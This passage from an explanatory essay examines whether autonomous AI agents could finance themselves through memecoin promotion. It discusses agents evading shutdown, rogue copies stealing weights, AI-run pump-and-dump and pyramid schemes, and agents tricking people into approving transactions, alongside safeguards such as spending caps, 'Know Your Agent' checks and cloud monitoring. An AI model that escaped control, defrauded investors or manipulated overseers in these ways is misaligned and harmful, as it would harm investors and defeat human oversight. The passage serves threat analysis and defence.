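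A developer who shares in the profits would be a more dependable ally. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy keeps a private wallet for its running costs and pays part of any surplus into a wallet it shares with the developer. The developer would then lose income by shutting the copies down. The researchers expect profit-sharing arrangements to appear before fully independent agents do, which seems right, because most people who pay to build something want a return.

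Ayrey, who set up Truth Terminal's foundation, did more for the bot's independence than hundreds of thousands of token holders. An agent might therefore gain more from its audience by finding a few similarly committed people with legal and technical skills than by selling to everyone else.

### Would a rogue AI bother with memecoins?

A sceptic can accept nearly everything in these threat models and still doubt that attention markets matter to them, because money is rarely the main obstacle for a rogue AI. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that a rogue frontier model would first have to steal or recreate its own weights, and might then need specialised hardware that few companies have. Profits from a joke token would solve neither problem. A model capable enough to solve both would probably have better ways to make money.

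Growth would also make the agent easier to catch. A promotion works by attracting attention, and running more copies means more accounts, payments and rented computers for investigators to find. If the agent bought computing power from ordinary companies, they could cut it off. AI companies and governments would have far more computing power to look for it with.

The evidence so far supports the sceptic. Truth Terminal depended on people throughout, the Alibaba agent did not promote anything, and the newest replication experiments used no money.

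Qu and colleagues reply to several of these objections. They argue that an agent doesn't have to be profitable all the time or in every kind of work. One successful promotion could pay for years of cheap operation. Even a few agents that nobody could shut down might do serious harm, as early computer viruses and networks of hijacked machines did. Companies and governments can make such agents rarer, they argue, but can't prevent them entirely, because copies can run in many countries.

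These replies show that a small, persistent agent is possible, and the sizing example supports them, since $50,000 would last a frugal agent for years. They are much weaker evidence that such an agent could grow enough to threaten a whole society. To grow that much, it would need income that rises with the number of its copies. Attention markets are unlikely to provide that, although token promotion is a plausible source of starting money.

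The sceptic's argument also concerns a rogue AI, meaning one that has escaped its owner's control and pursues goals the owner doesn't share. Marino and Juels' pyramid scheme, by contrast, begins with an owner who asks for profit, leaves the method open and may be happy with the result. Qu and colleagues likewise limit their analysis to agents that keep the overall goal their developer gave them. Such an agent wouldn't have to steal its weights or hide from its owner, who would pay for the computers and pass the identity checks.

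An even more familiar case is a person who plans a fraud and uses AI to write the posts, as bandcampro did. The AI makes the scheme cheaper but acquires nothing for itself. Police can arrest the person, and the AI company can close their account.

The most likely route from today's cases to those in the threat models starts with an owner who gives an agent a profit target and little supervision. The agent could learn that false promotion is profitable, and the owner would have a financial reason not to look too closely. If the owner later lost interest, died or lost the keys, an agent with enough savings and a host that accepted crypto might keep running with no one in control of it, even though it had never tried to escape.

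### Limits at wallets, exchanges and cloud companies

The simplest safeguard is a spending cap that the model cannot change. If an agent holds $10,000 and can spend only $200 a day, a mistake or theft can lose at most $200 each day, which gives someone time to notice. Allen and colleagues also recommend limiting how often an agent can trade and automatically suspending it if it suddenly spends much faster than usual. Marino and Juels suggest wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's, though they warn that an agent might learn how to get people to approve transactions carelessly.

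Developers have already tried some of these controls with real money. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, users gave agents ETH to trade for up to 21 days. Software around the model checked each proposed trade before carrying it out, and the agents could trade only a fixed set of tokens. A fixed list is a particularly good defence against pump-and-dumps because it prevents an agent from trading a token it has just created.

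These controls protect people only from agents whose owners install them. An agent that created its own wallet would have no cap, so the companies that deal with it would have to set the limits. Allen and colleagues explain that since 2013, US rules have focused on businesses that exchange crypto for ordinary money and have largely left alone people who only spend it. An agent that holds its own keys and pays other programs directly might never use a regulated exchange. If no person directed its payments, it is also unclear whom a regulator could hold responsible.

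*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks to supplement the checks financial companies already make on customers. A company would record who owns an agent, which model it runs, what its wallet may do, how much it may transfer and how someone can withdraw its authority. It would keep monitoring the agent, since an owner can quickly change the model or its tools. The checks would work well for owners who cooperate, but an agent using an account it had paid a person to open would look like an ordinary customer unless its behaviour revealed that it was an agent. Stablecoin issuers have more power over an uncooperative agent, since they can freeze its coins without knowing who owns the wallet.

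Cloud companies could look for programs that repeatedly rent computers, install the same software and pay from newly created wallets. Qu and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring, along with extra steps to confirm that customers are human. Large orders are the easiest to check, but an agent that wanted only a few chips could use marketplaces where people rent out their own hardware, often at lower prices. Allen and colleagues think these marketplaces are suitable for running models but poorly suited to training very large ones, because the connections between machines are slow. It would therefore be difficult to stop an agent from renting enough hardware to keep running, but much easier to stop it from renting enough to train a successor.
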